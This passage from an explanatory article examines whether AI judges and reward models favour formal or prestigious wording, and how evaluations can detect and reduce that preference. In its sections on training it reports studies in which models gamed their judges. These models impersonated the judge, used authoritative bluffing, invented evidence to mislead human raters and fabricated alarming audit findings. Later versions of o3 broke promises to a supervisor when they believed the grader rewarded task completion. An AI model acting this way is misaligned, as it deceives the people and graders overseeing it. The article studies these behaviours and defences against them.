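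*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) studies a similar loss of variety in training where a program checks the answers. It derives an equation in which the change in a response's probability at each step depends partly on how probable the response already is. If two wordings earn the same bonus, the one that starts out more common can therefore gain more probability at each step.

### Formal wording can spread without a biased judge

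A model may also become more formal when the judge gives no bonus for formality. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that a trait can spread just because it tends to occur in high-scoring answers. They describe the change with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait of the text itself, such as formality, the equation is

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s),$$

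where $s$ is 1 for a formal answer and 0 for a plain one, $T$ is the average of $s$, and $\omega$ is the factor by which training changes an answer's probability. In the earlier example with even odds, $\omega$ is 1.76 for formal answers and 0.24 for plain ones. The covariance is 0.38, which takes the formal share from 50% to 88%.

The equation doesn't depend on why formal answers became more likely. If correct answers are formal more often than wrong ones, rewarding only correctness will also make formal answers more common.

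Soubki and colleagues tested the idea by training a very small language model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that included a suggested answer. They rewarded it only for correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. With four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is twice as likely to be correct as a random guess, so the model had learned a useful shortcut that failed when the suggestions became unreliable.

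Formal wording could spread in the same way, although this experiment didn't test that. An increase in formality during training therefore doesn't by itself show that the judge prefers formal wording.

### Training models to convince people

Researchers first saw this kind of problem with human raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgments. They scored the answers with reward models they had trained on human ratings. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

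After the model was trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. With one of the two reward models for the passages, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For programs, that share rose by 18.3 points.

The raters had only three minutes per question and ten per program, so they couldn't check everything. Some of what the models learned affected content, such as inventing evidence or choosing it selectively. Other changes affected form, since the programs became harder to read. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to exploit what a judge fails to check, but it doesn't show how much wording contributes.

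Later studies turned to AI judges and to ways of preventing the problem, including debate.

### A stronger model against a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic can stop a model from exploiting its judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge provides the scores. Reward hacking means getting a higher score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task better.

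The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 66% of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge, which was not updated during training. The judge voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of votes that said it was. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

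With no critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It began to use authoritative language, rely on mathematical shortcuts and claim that problems were flawed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its responses contained comments that impersonated the judge. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Authoritative language is the trick closest to prestige wording, but Kenton and colleagues didn't test the tricks separately, and impersonating the judge may have earned most of the extra reward. A model can also learn to praise itself. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a small model graded its own answers during training, and in one of the 60 runs it learned to call its answer "a full Band 10/10".

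### What the critic changed

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read each solution and wrote a short critique before the judge voted. The critic's reward was one minus the solver's. The judge's verdicts stayed close to their initial accuracy for much longer, and the solver's accuracy no longer collapsed after its peak.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
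|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers instead of a judge | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stable accuracy more important than the higher peak. Without correct answers to check against, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

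Part of that stability may come from slower training. In the debate version, the researchers made each adjustment to the model a quarter as large and used only half of each batch to train the solver. Both changes would delay reward hacking even if the critiques had no effect, though they don't explain the higher peak as easily.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early tests without a word limit, its critiques became much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long text. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. At 150 words, the critic still used more bold text and emphatic language, and it sometimes dominated. The researchers think that without such limits, debate training probably leads to exploiting the judge by default. However, the limits also leave less room to explain a subtle error.

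The style of the arguments mattered more with a weaker judge. When the researchers turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and kept its responses below fifty words, the critic often bluffed, inventing quotations and using capitals for emphasis, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply improved both the judge's verdicts and the solver's accuracy, even though the replies also used capitals and accusatory language.

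Training a critic to convince the judge of the truth was also hard. The critic learned to label solutions accurately when it was rewarded for correct labels, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct label. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

Kenton and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over from maths to subjective questions, where a judge may find it harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one. Wording could also matter most on those questions. The researchers don't fully understand why debate worked. The solver and judge were also similar models, so the setup differs from one in which a human supervises a system far more capable than any person.

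### Does pairwise scoring make it worse?

Having the judge compare answers increased reward hacking in one study and reduced it in another. When Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions at once, without a critic, the model exploited it faster than when the judge saw one. The judge was choosing partly on factors other than correctness, possibly including confident wording.

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite when they trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When each investigation was rewarded on its own, the model learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations of the same model in the same scenario were less prone to this problem. The two studies used different tasks and judges, so they don't show which kind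 of scoring is less vulnerable to prestigious-sounding language.

### Learning what the grader likes

A model could also write formally because it has worked out that its judge prefers formal wording. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) uses "reward-seeking" to mean reasoning about what will earn reward and acting on it, and distinguishes this from reward hacking. A game-playing program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is hacking its reward without any concept of reward. Similarly, a model could pick up a formal style without ever thinking about the judge. The difference matters after training because a reward-seeker might change its style to suit a judge with different preferences, whereas a model that writes formally out of habit would be more likely to keep doing so.

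In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The models then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

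A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Later versions also followed the grader's preferences more on arbitrary matters of coding style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues didn't study register, but a model that changes its quotation marks to suit a grader might also change how formally it writes.

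This doesn't happen in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed replication in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, though it doesn't study register. One such pressure could come from the variety of tasks in training. If judges reward formal wording in many kinds of task, training on all of them reinforces the same habit, whereas a specific piece of knowledge, such as why ice floats, helps with very few questions. But Jadhav and colleagues' judges marked down informal essays and hardly penalised informal maths, so formal wording may raise scores in too few kinds of task to spread this way.

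## How can an evaluation detect a preference for prestige wording?

An evaluation can detect a preference for prestige wording by giving the judge a right and a wrong answer to each question, with each answer written in every wording being tested. Researchers can then compare how much wording and correctness affect the judge's judgments. Most experiments so far have used only part of this design, for example by rewording right answers without including wrong ones.

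### The procedure

1. Choose questions with known answers, from ones the judge finds easy to ones it often gets wrong. A set of easy questions could miss the preference.
2. Write a right answer and a plausible wrong answer to each question in plain language, about equally long and detailed.
3. Put both answers in every guise. Each guise should change one part of the prestige register, such as dialect or formality. An extra guise can combine all the parts.
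4. Ask speakers of each variety whether its versions sound natural, and ask fact-checkers whether all versions of an answer make the same claim.
5. Have the judge score each text on its own, then choose between texts in pairs, with every pair shown in both orders.
6. Repeat some judgments with nothing changed, to measure how much the judge varies by chance.
7. Ask people from the intended audience to rate the same texts.
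8. Run the evaluation again with a judge that has instructions to favour prestige wording.

Checking the texts is tedious, but faulty texts can produce large, convincing effects. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes an experiment in Turkish and English in which a length setting cut some of the machine-written wrong answers to a few words. This produced a statistically robust 32-point effect that was unrelated to language. Similarly, the penalty for hedging that Datta and Baitalik found vanished once they repaired their templates.

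Evaluators can also use questions with known answers to check whether the judge can tell right from wrong. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges gave right answers an average of 3.91 out of 5 and wrong ones 2.32. When the judges were shown the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, about twice as far apart. An evaluation should therefore give the judge a reference answer only if the judge will have one in practice.

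Showing a judge each pair of answers in both orders cancels any preference for a position. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. If the formal version always came first, that advantage would look like a preference for formality.

An evaluation needs repeated judgments because a judge may change its verdict on identical texts. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) compares how often scores disagree after the rating scale is reversed with how often they disagree when nothing has changed. An evaluation can test wording the same way, by comparing how often verdicts change after rewording with how often they change when the same text is judged again.

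Human ratings matter because people also have preferences about wording. *Polyrating* (2024) estimated that formality lowered a model's rating by 15 points with human judges and had less effect with LLM judges. Similarly, jargon that people disliked made little difference to reward models' scores.

Correlating the judge's scores with human scores isn't enough. If a judge takes one point off every answer in a dialect, its scores for those answers can still correlate perfectly with human scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares essay judges with trained human raters on severity and halo, the tendency to let one quality of an essay affect the scores for its others. A halo would explain why confident wording raises a paper's score for evidence.

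Researchers can test the evaluation itself by running it on a judge they have deliberately biased toward prestige wording, as in the peer-review study of polished and confident English. If the evaluation misses that preference, finding no preference in an ordinary judge is only weak evidence that it has none.

### One question worked through

This example uses an answer to "Why does ice float?" in three guises: African American English (AAE), plain standard English and formal standard English. The scores are invented, and each represents the average of five judgments on a ten-point scale.

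| Guise | Right answer | Score | Wrong answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | Ice float because it take up more room than the water it froze from. | 6.6 | Ice float because it trap lots of tiny air bubbles when the water freeze. | 5.4 |
| Plain | Ice floats because it takes up more room than the water it froze from. | 7.0 | Ice floats because it traps lots of tiny air bubbles when the water freezes. | 6.2 |
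| Formal | Ice floats because it occupies more space than the water from which it formed. | 7.6 | Ice floats because it retains numerous minute bubbles of air when the water freezes. | 7.2 |

Formal wording adds 0.6 points to the right answer and 1.0 to the wrong one, so the guise effect of formality is

$$\frac{(7.6-7.0)+(7.2-6.2)}{2} = 0.8.$$

The guise effect of standard dialect is the plain score minus the African American English (AAE) score. It is 0.4 for the right answer and 0.8 for the wrong one, or 0.6 on average.

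The correctness effect is the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's score in the same guise, averaged over the guises:

$$\frac{(6.6-5.4)+(7.0-6.2)+(7.6-7.2)}{3} = 0.8.$$

On this question, then, formal wording is worth as much as being right. To see what that does to verdicts, subtract each wrong answer's score from each right answer's score:

| | Wrong: AAE | Wrong: plain | Wrong: formal |
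|---|---|---|---|
| **Right: AAE** | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| **Right: plain** | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| **Right: formal** | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The right answer leads in seven of the nine comparisons, including all three in which the guises match. It falls behind only when the wrong answer is formal and the right one isn't. An experiment that only compared answers in the same guise would have found no errors by the judge.

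These leads come from absolute scores. The procedure also has the judge choose between two texts, because those choices may differ from the scores. The six texts make 15 pairs, so showing each pair in both orders three times takes 90 judgments per question.

One question can't give a rate of changed verdicts, so suppose the researchers run 200. When both answers are plain, the judge picks the right one on 160 questions. On those 160, the researchers make only the wrong answer formal, and the judge now picks it 28 times. But when they simply repeat the plain comparison, it picks the wrong answer 8 times. The rate of verdicts changed by wording is

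$$\frac{28}{160} - \frac{8}{160} = 12.5\%.$$

Without the repeats, the researchers would have reported 17.5%. They should also write only the correct answer in formal language, as in the register-swap debate, to see how often the same preference helps the judge choose correctly.

The sample is 200 questions, even though the judge makes 18,000 pairwise judgments. Judgments about the same question tend to go the same way, so a test that treats them as independent will find statistically significant effects too easily.

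### Why an original and its rewrite make a bad pair

An easier way to make versions of an answer that differ only in wording is to have a language model reword an existing one, but the model may also change things it wasn't asked to change. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a film review that began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". A reward model scored it at −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote the review so that it no longer began with a vowel, and the score rose to −5.6.

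When GPT-4o rewrote the review so that it no longer began with a vowel, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose by two points. When it rewrote its own version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, which suggests that the opening vowel had not lowered the original score.

Their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), uses this second rewrite. It ignores the original's score and compares the first rewrite with the second. Suppose a judge adds $b$ points for formal wording, and rewriting in either direction changes the score by a further $e$ points, for example by correcting typos. The formal version's apparent advantage is then:

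| Texts compared | Formal original | Plain original |
|---|---|---|
| Original and rewrite | $b-e$ | $b+e$ |
| Rewrite and second rewrite | $b$ | $b$ |

Suppose formal wording raises a judge's score by $b=0.3$ and going through the rewriter raises it by $e=0.5$. If we compare originals with their rewrites, the formal version's score minus the plain version's is −0.2 when the originals are formal and 0.8 when they are plain. The same judge seems to dislike formal wording in one dataset and to like it a lot in the other. Rewriting twice gives 0.3 in both datasets, because both texts in the comparison have been through the rewriter and $e$ cancels out.

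A negative $e$, meaning that rewriting makes a text worse, could help explain why Mire and colleagues' two sets of AAE pairs gave conflicting results.

Reber and colleagues tested RATE by adding typos to reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect the reward model's score, so the true effect was close to zero. As they added more typos, a comparison of originals with rewrites showed a growing penalty for vowels, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. They got a similar result with a program that classifies the sentiment of reviews. A review's length should hardly affect its sentiment score, and RATE's estimate stayed near zero even when the longer reviews in the sample were mostly positive.

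In leading reward models, the effects of length and complexity were much smaller when measured with RATE than when long answers were simply compared with short ones, or complex answers with simple ones. Kousha and Thelwall's correlation between complex abstracts and ChatGPT's scores could likewise overstate the effect of complexity.

RATE requires that the unwanted changes not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add the same number of points whatever the guise. Rewrites that change formality may come close to meeting both conditions. Rewrites that change dialect probably don't, because a language model is likely to write better standard English than African American English (AAE). The errors it makes in AAE would disappear when it translated the text back, so they wouldn't cancel out. Testing dialects therefore seems to require answers written by speakers.

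Rewriting formal answers plainly and rewriting plain answers formally can also have effects of different sizes, since a judge may lower its score for lost formality more than it raises it for added formality. It therefore makes sense to report the two effects separately. Researchers still have to read some of the rewrites, and Reber and colleagues admit that judging whether a rewrite changed the right thing is subjective. Producing the rewrites is cheap, though; two each for 25,000 film reviews cost about $60.

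### Scoring alone and side by side

Kondapally and colleagues found larger gaps between African American English (AAE) and standard English with side-by-side scoring than with absolute scoring. Their two main measures capture different things.

One version of Cohen's d, like the one in Jadhav and colleagues' study, divides the average score difference by the standard deviation of the differences. It therefore grows when the differences become more consistent, even if their average stays the same. If standard English leads by 0.3 points on average and the standard deviation is 0.6, d is 0.5. If side-by-side scoring reduces the standard deviation to 0.4 without changing the average, d rises to 0.75.

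The other measure, the counterfactual fairness gap, is the average size of the difference, whatever its direction, like Ji and colleagues' Style Bias Index. It can therefore be large when d is small. When Llama 3.1 8B rated tweets one at a time, it had the largest gaps of the three models but mostly small values of d, which suggests that the dialect often changed its scores, raising some and lowering others.

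Side-by-side scoring generally raised both d and the gap. Greater consistency alone would have raised d but lowered the gap, so the average difference between the dialects probably grew. This would be easier to check if studies reported the average difference in points next to d.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried labeling each tweet with its dialect. With side-by-side scoring, the labels made the differences larger for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. An evaluation could add such labels to answers without changing their wording. If the scores change, the judge is responding to the group as well as the language.

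Pairwise tests can't replace absolute ones, however, because they miss differences that matter when a judge is used as a filter. One of Zhou and colleagues' reward models picked the better response in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs. But when all languages had the same passing score, it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

To compare two formats fairly, researchers have to use the same items in both. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), an audit of AI decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, changing the instructions seemed to change the size of a racial gap. The effect disappeared when the analysis used only applications that appeared under both sets of instructions, because it had come from differences in the mix of applications.

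### When the rating scale creates the bias

A scale with a top and a bottom can make a judge look biased when it isn't. Suppose a judge's assessments of the standard and dialect versions of an answer have the same average, but the dialect assessments vary more. For a very good answer, they might range from 9 to 10 in standard English and from 8 to 11 in dialect, with both averaging 9.5. If the scale stops at 10, an 11 is recorded as a 10, which lowers the dialect version's average score. At the bottom of the scale, a 0 is recorded as a 1, which raises the average.

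| Answer | Guise | Assessments | Recorded scores | Recorded average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Standard | 9, 10 | 9, 10 | 9.5 |
| Right | Dialect | 8, 11 | 8, 10 | 9.0 |
| Wrong | Standard | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1.5 |
| Wrong | Dialect | 0, 3 | 1, 3 | 2.0 |

The right answer appears to lose half a point for its dialect, and the wrong answer appears to gain half a point. An evaluation with only right answers would seem to show a bias against the dialect. Including wrong answers reveals the inconsistency, because a real bias against the dialect should lower both scores. This inconsistency is plausible, since reward models are worse at telling good answers from bad ones in African American English.

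The limits of a scale can also hide a real preference. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, right answers averaged 4.90 out of 5 when the judges saw the correct answer, so wording could raise that average by at most 0.10. Jadhav and colleagues' maths scores had the same problem. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges' ratings tend to bunch near the top of the scale and often tie.

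Comparisons between effects are especially easy to misread. In the ice example, formal wording raised the wrong answer's score by 1.0 points, from 6.2 to 7.2, and the right answer's by 0.6, from 7 to 7.6. If the judge is reluctant to give high marks, both steps may take the same amount of improvement, so the larger gain doesn't show that formality helps errors more. Yamauchi (2019) discusses the same difficulty in surveys about gun control, where researchers compare changes in ratings between groups. The usual method treats every step on the scale as equal, which ratings don't justify. His alternative treats each rating as a rough reading of a continuous opinion and estimates the changes in that opinion. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that more data won't solve the problem by itself, because the distortion stays the same however many ratings there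 are.

A simple check is to leave out scores near the ends of the scale and see whether the effect remains. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) did this in a study of how earlier scores affect a judge's own. In one condition, scores fell, and the drop looked larger for answers that had started near the top of a five-point scale. That could have been a ceiling effect, since a score at the top can only go down. But when the researchers left out the scores near the ceiling, 50 of the remaining 60 effects were still negative, with an average of −0.23 points, so a ceiling effect could not fully explain the drop.

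Researchers can reduce ties by averaging all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the judge gives each one, instead of using the single number the judge writes. If the judge has a 60% chance of giving a formal answer a 9 and a 40% chance of giving it a 10, the weighted score is 9.4. A plain answer with chances of 80% and 20% gets 9.2. Each answer would usually receive a 9 under ordinary scoring, so the two would tie. The weighted score still can't go above 10, so pairwise comparisons, which have no ceiling, are a useful second check.

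### How many pairs are enough?

Ties also reduce the effective size of an experiment. Suppose that a judge prefers the formal version in 60% of the pairs where it has a preference, and the plain version in 40%. How many such pairs would researchers need to detect this? The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that if the preference is real, the experiment has an 80% chance of finding it at the 5% significance level. The approximate number of untied pairs is

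$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84 \times \sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6-0.5}\right)^2 \approx 194.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 0.5 is the standard deviation of a single choice when there is no preference, and the square root is the standard deviation when the preference is 60:40.

The peer-review study compared native-like with non-native-like English in 504 papers, but GPT-5.5 gave the two versions the same score 69% of the time, leaving only about 156 untied pairs. With that many pairs, the study had about a 71% chance of detecting a 60:40 preference. It would have needed about 626 papers to reach 80%.

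If 69% of pairs are ties, a 60:40 split among the rest has a modest effect, giving the favoured version a net advantage in about 6 papers out of 100. Smaller preferences are much harder to detect. GPT-5.5's split was 17 to 14, or roughly 55:45, and detecting a true preference of that size would take about 783 untied pairs, which would require about 2,500 papers.

A non-significant result doesn't show that a judge ignores wording. To show that any effect of wording is too small to matter, researchers can decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* does this for differences between groups, with a margin of 0.09 rating points. For wording, a sensible margin would depend on how much correctness changes the judge's ratings.

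Noise is a serious problem in ordinary benchmarks too. *Ask Which, Not How Good* found that a difference between two AI systems had to reach 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, depending on the benchmark, to stand out from noise. The median improvement that papers had reported was only 0.28 points. Matched guises should detect smaller differences, since the two texts differ only in wording, but few of the guise effects in research-paper reviews were much larger than 0.28 points.

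### Why not just ask the judge?

Judges' explanations mostly leave out what influenced their choices, so reading them is not a reliable test, though it would be a much easier one. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) showed six judges pairs of answers with labels describing each answer's author, for example one as educated and the other as uneducated. Each judge picked the better answer and gave a brief reason. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again. They used 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of creative texts.

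They report two measures. The verdict shift rate measures how far the labels moved the judge's choices, and the cue acknowledgment rate is the share of explanations that mentioned the label. These are the results for the education labels on creative writing:

| Judge | Verdict shift towards "educated" (points) | Explanations mentioning the label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19 | 3.0 |
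| Gemma 3 27B | 35 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 74 | 13.0 |

Swapping the labels moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 65 points, but its explanations gave almost no hint that the labels mattered. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study that used the same two measures, found no explanations that mentioned a label.

A judge can also mention a label that has little effect on its choices. When factual answers were labeled as written by a Black or white person, Qwen3 mentioned the labels in 46% of its explanations, but swapping them shifted its choices by only 3 points. A reader who relied on the explanations would have worried about race, where there was little sign of bias, and missed most of the bias about education.

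Marioriyad and colleagues define the shift rate as the share of verdicts that change, but their tables give a net figure, the difference in how often the judge picked the first answer under the two labellings. If swapping the labels changes 20 verdicts out of 100, ten in each direction, the share is 20% and the net figure is zero. A small net figure could therefore hide an erratic judge. An evaluation of wording should report both figures, along with how often verdicts change when nothing is swapped.

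The setup may have discouraged honest explanations. The judge's instructions were to consider correctness and clarity, so an explanation that mentioned an author's education would have shown that the judge hadn't followed them. The required format also put the verdict before the reason, so the judge had already chosen when it began to explain. All six models are now old, and a judge that reasons before choosing might reveal more.

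Explanations are probably even less useful for detecting a preference for wording. It's easy to check whether an explanation mentions a label, because the label is a separate sentence. But formal wording is part of the answer, and a judge that prefers it will probably call the answer "clearer" or "more precise", which are legitimate reasons if they are true. Fact-checkers can compare the two versions to see whether the formal one is more precise, but that evidence comes from the texts, not from the judge's explanation.

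## Can the preference be removed?

The preference can be only partly removed. Warnings, step-by-step reasoning and retraining have each made some judges less responsive to jargon, confident wording or formatting, but the gains vary a lot between judges. Some fixes overcorrect, so the judge marks down the wording it used to reward. Rewriting every answer in the same style before judging avoids that problem, but this can correct mistakes in a wrong answer.

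### Warning the judge

The simplest remedy is a warning in the prompt. In Jadhav and colleagues' study, judges told to ignore style still marked down informal essays. More specific warnings worked better in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to rewrite answers to factual questions so that the wording favoured the wrong answer. In one set of 500 pairs, the wrong answer gained scholarly jargon and invented citations while the right one stayed plain. In another, the wrong answer sounded certain and the right one was hedged.

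Each judge first received an ordinary prompt, then one that described the bias. In a third condition, self-critique, the judge checked its first verdict for signs of bias and reconsidered it. The table shows how often each judge picked the right answer.

| Judge | Wording of the wrong answer | Ordinary prompt (%) | Warning (%) | Self-critique (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Scholarly | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
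| gpt-oss-120b | Scholarly | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Scholarly | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Confident | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Confident | 92.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Confident | 92.8 | 96.4 | 96.2 |

The scholarly set comes closer than RM-Bench to testing prestigious wording against correctness, and all three judges chose the wrong answer on it quite often. But an invented citation is also false evidence, so the judges may have responded to the apparent evidence rather than the language. The figures also include errors the judges would have made even if both answers had been plainly worded.

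Claude got 106 of the scholarly pairs wrong with the ordinary prompt. The warning corrected 62 of these errors, and self-critique only 28. In its critiques, Claude typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased.

Over-correction could explain part of these gains. The scholarly or confident answer was wrong in every pair, so a judge that responded to the warning by always picking the plainer answer would get a perfect score. Testing for this requires pairs in which the scholarly answer is right.

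### Reasoning before the verdict

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared nine strategies, including an ordinary prompt, on five judges. To measure formatting bias, he gave them the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. His bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers Markdown minus the share in which it prefers prose. With the ordinary prompt, the score ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

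On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. GPT-4o preferred it 53% of the time, close to the human rate. Two annotators are too few to estimate the human rate precisely, but most of the gaps between the judges and the annotators are large.

Asking for step-by-step analysis before the verdict reduced this bias more than any other strategy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.68 to 0.49, so most of the preference remained.

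A strategy that combined reasoning, a rubric and both answer orders raised Claude's agreement with human preferences from 58.0% to 69.5% on a set of chatbot comparisons, though it required a second call to the model. But Claude's preference for Markdown rose slightly, to 0.73, so a developer who checked only agreement with people would have wrongly thought the judge was fixed.

Showing a judge the two answers in both orders can also reduce its accuracy if it must call a tie whenever its verdicts differ. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer has superficial appeal, this rule lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% because it discarded correct verdicts.

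In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) studied small Qwen 3 models that can reason before answering. Reasoning made the 4-billion-parameter model about 10.5 points more accurate and took 1.8 times as much computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by only 4.5 points and took about eight times as much computation. When the researchers padded the worse answer with extra words, reasoning raised the model's score from 73.9 to 83.5.

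Reasoning helped about as much without padding, so the model may simply have got better at recognising right answers. In the earlier formula, that raises $c$, the points for correctness, and leaves $b$, the points for wording, unchanged. This still helps, because fewer verdicts are then close enough for wording to decide. But the model must be able to do the task. The smallest one, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on difficult chat and safety comparisons even with reasoning.

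### Telling the judge which style to discount

Ji and colleagues' module, SciStyleExtractor, gives the judge a short report on each research idea. The report identifies the style, estimates how far it departs from neutral wording and lists what the judge should discount. The researchers left the judge unchanged and trained the module so that the judge's scores with its reports would match those with ideal reports.

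On average across the four general-purpose judges, the module raised the Adversarial Win Rate from 0.554 to 0.899. This rate measures how often a good plain idea beats a weak persuasive one. The Substance Recognition Rate rose from 0.504 to 0.759, but the Style Bias Index fell only from 0.566 to 0.501.

That pattern suggests the module did more than remove a preference for style. Its reports can indicate whether an idea's wording is merely stylistic, so they may supply part of the judgment the judge is supposed to make.

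The researchers compared four kinds of help for one judge, Qwen3.5-4B:

| Help | Style Bias Index | Substance Recognition Rate | Adversarial Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| Instruction to consider style | 0.746 | 0.750 | 0.773 |
| Report from a general language model | 1.279 | 0.497 | 1.000 |
| Report from the trained module | 0.380 | 0.890 | 0.953 |

The general language model's reports produced a perfect Adversarial Win Rate but made the judge much worse at recognising better science. The judge probably penalised persuasive wording so heavily that it missed differences in quality. The win rate alone would not have shown this over-correction.

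### Training on pairs in which jargon loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the reward models themselves through counterfactual data augmentation. They looked for training pairs in which neither response contained much jargon, and had GPT-4o add jargon to the rejected one. They then fine-tuned the models to prefer the originally chosen response over the rewritten one. They did the same for length, vagueness, list formatting and sycophancy.

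Miscalibration, the rate at which models disagreed with people, fell from an average of 39.4% to 32.5% across the five features. The average gap between how often models and people chose the altered response fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Miscalibration for jargon fell by 17.1 points. When the researchers treated length, jargon and vagueness together, the models chose the response with jargon about 23% of the time, down from 47.5% and close to the human rate of 20.9%. This lowered RewardBench scores by about 0.9%.

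The same method increased miscalibration for two features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models already chose lists about as often as people did and sycophantic answers less often, so training against these features pushed them further from human preferences.

The Bradley–Terry formula shows why this can happen. Suppose the preferred answer leads by $c$ points and the jargon added to the rejected answer is worth $b$. The training loss for the pair is

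$$\log\left(1+e^{-(c-b)}\right).$$

The loss keeps falling as $b$ drops below zero, so these pairs push the model to penalise jargon rather than ignore it. The rest of the training data can counteract this, so the result depends on the mix of data.

Training on ties would have a different effect. If two equally good answers differ only in jargon, and each is the labelled winner half the time, the average loss is

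$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+e^{-b})+\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+e^{b}),$$

which is smallest at $b=0$. Wang and colleagues cite a proof, for a simplified model, that adding such ties makes preference training less vulnerable to irrelevant features. Matched guises are natural material for them.

The right target for $b$ depends on which readers the judge should match. For readers who choose jargon 20.9% of the time, $b$ should be about −1.3, not zero. A judge for medical specialists might need a different value.

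*RewardExplainer* (2026) automates the search for features to train against. It generates explanations of a reward model's preferences, selects the ones that seem unrelated to quality, and adds the features they describe to rejected answers. This could find a preference that nobody thought to test, but it carries the same risk of over-correction because the features again appear only in rejected answers.

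### Making dialect scores match

Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give a tweet in African American English (AAE) the same trait scores as its standard English version. They used the model's own scores for the standard version as the target for both.

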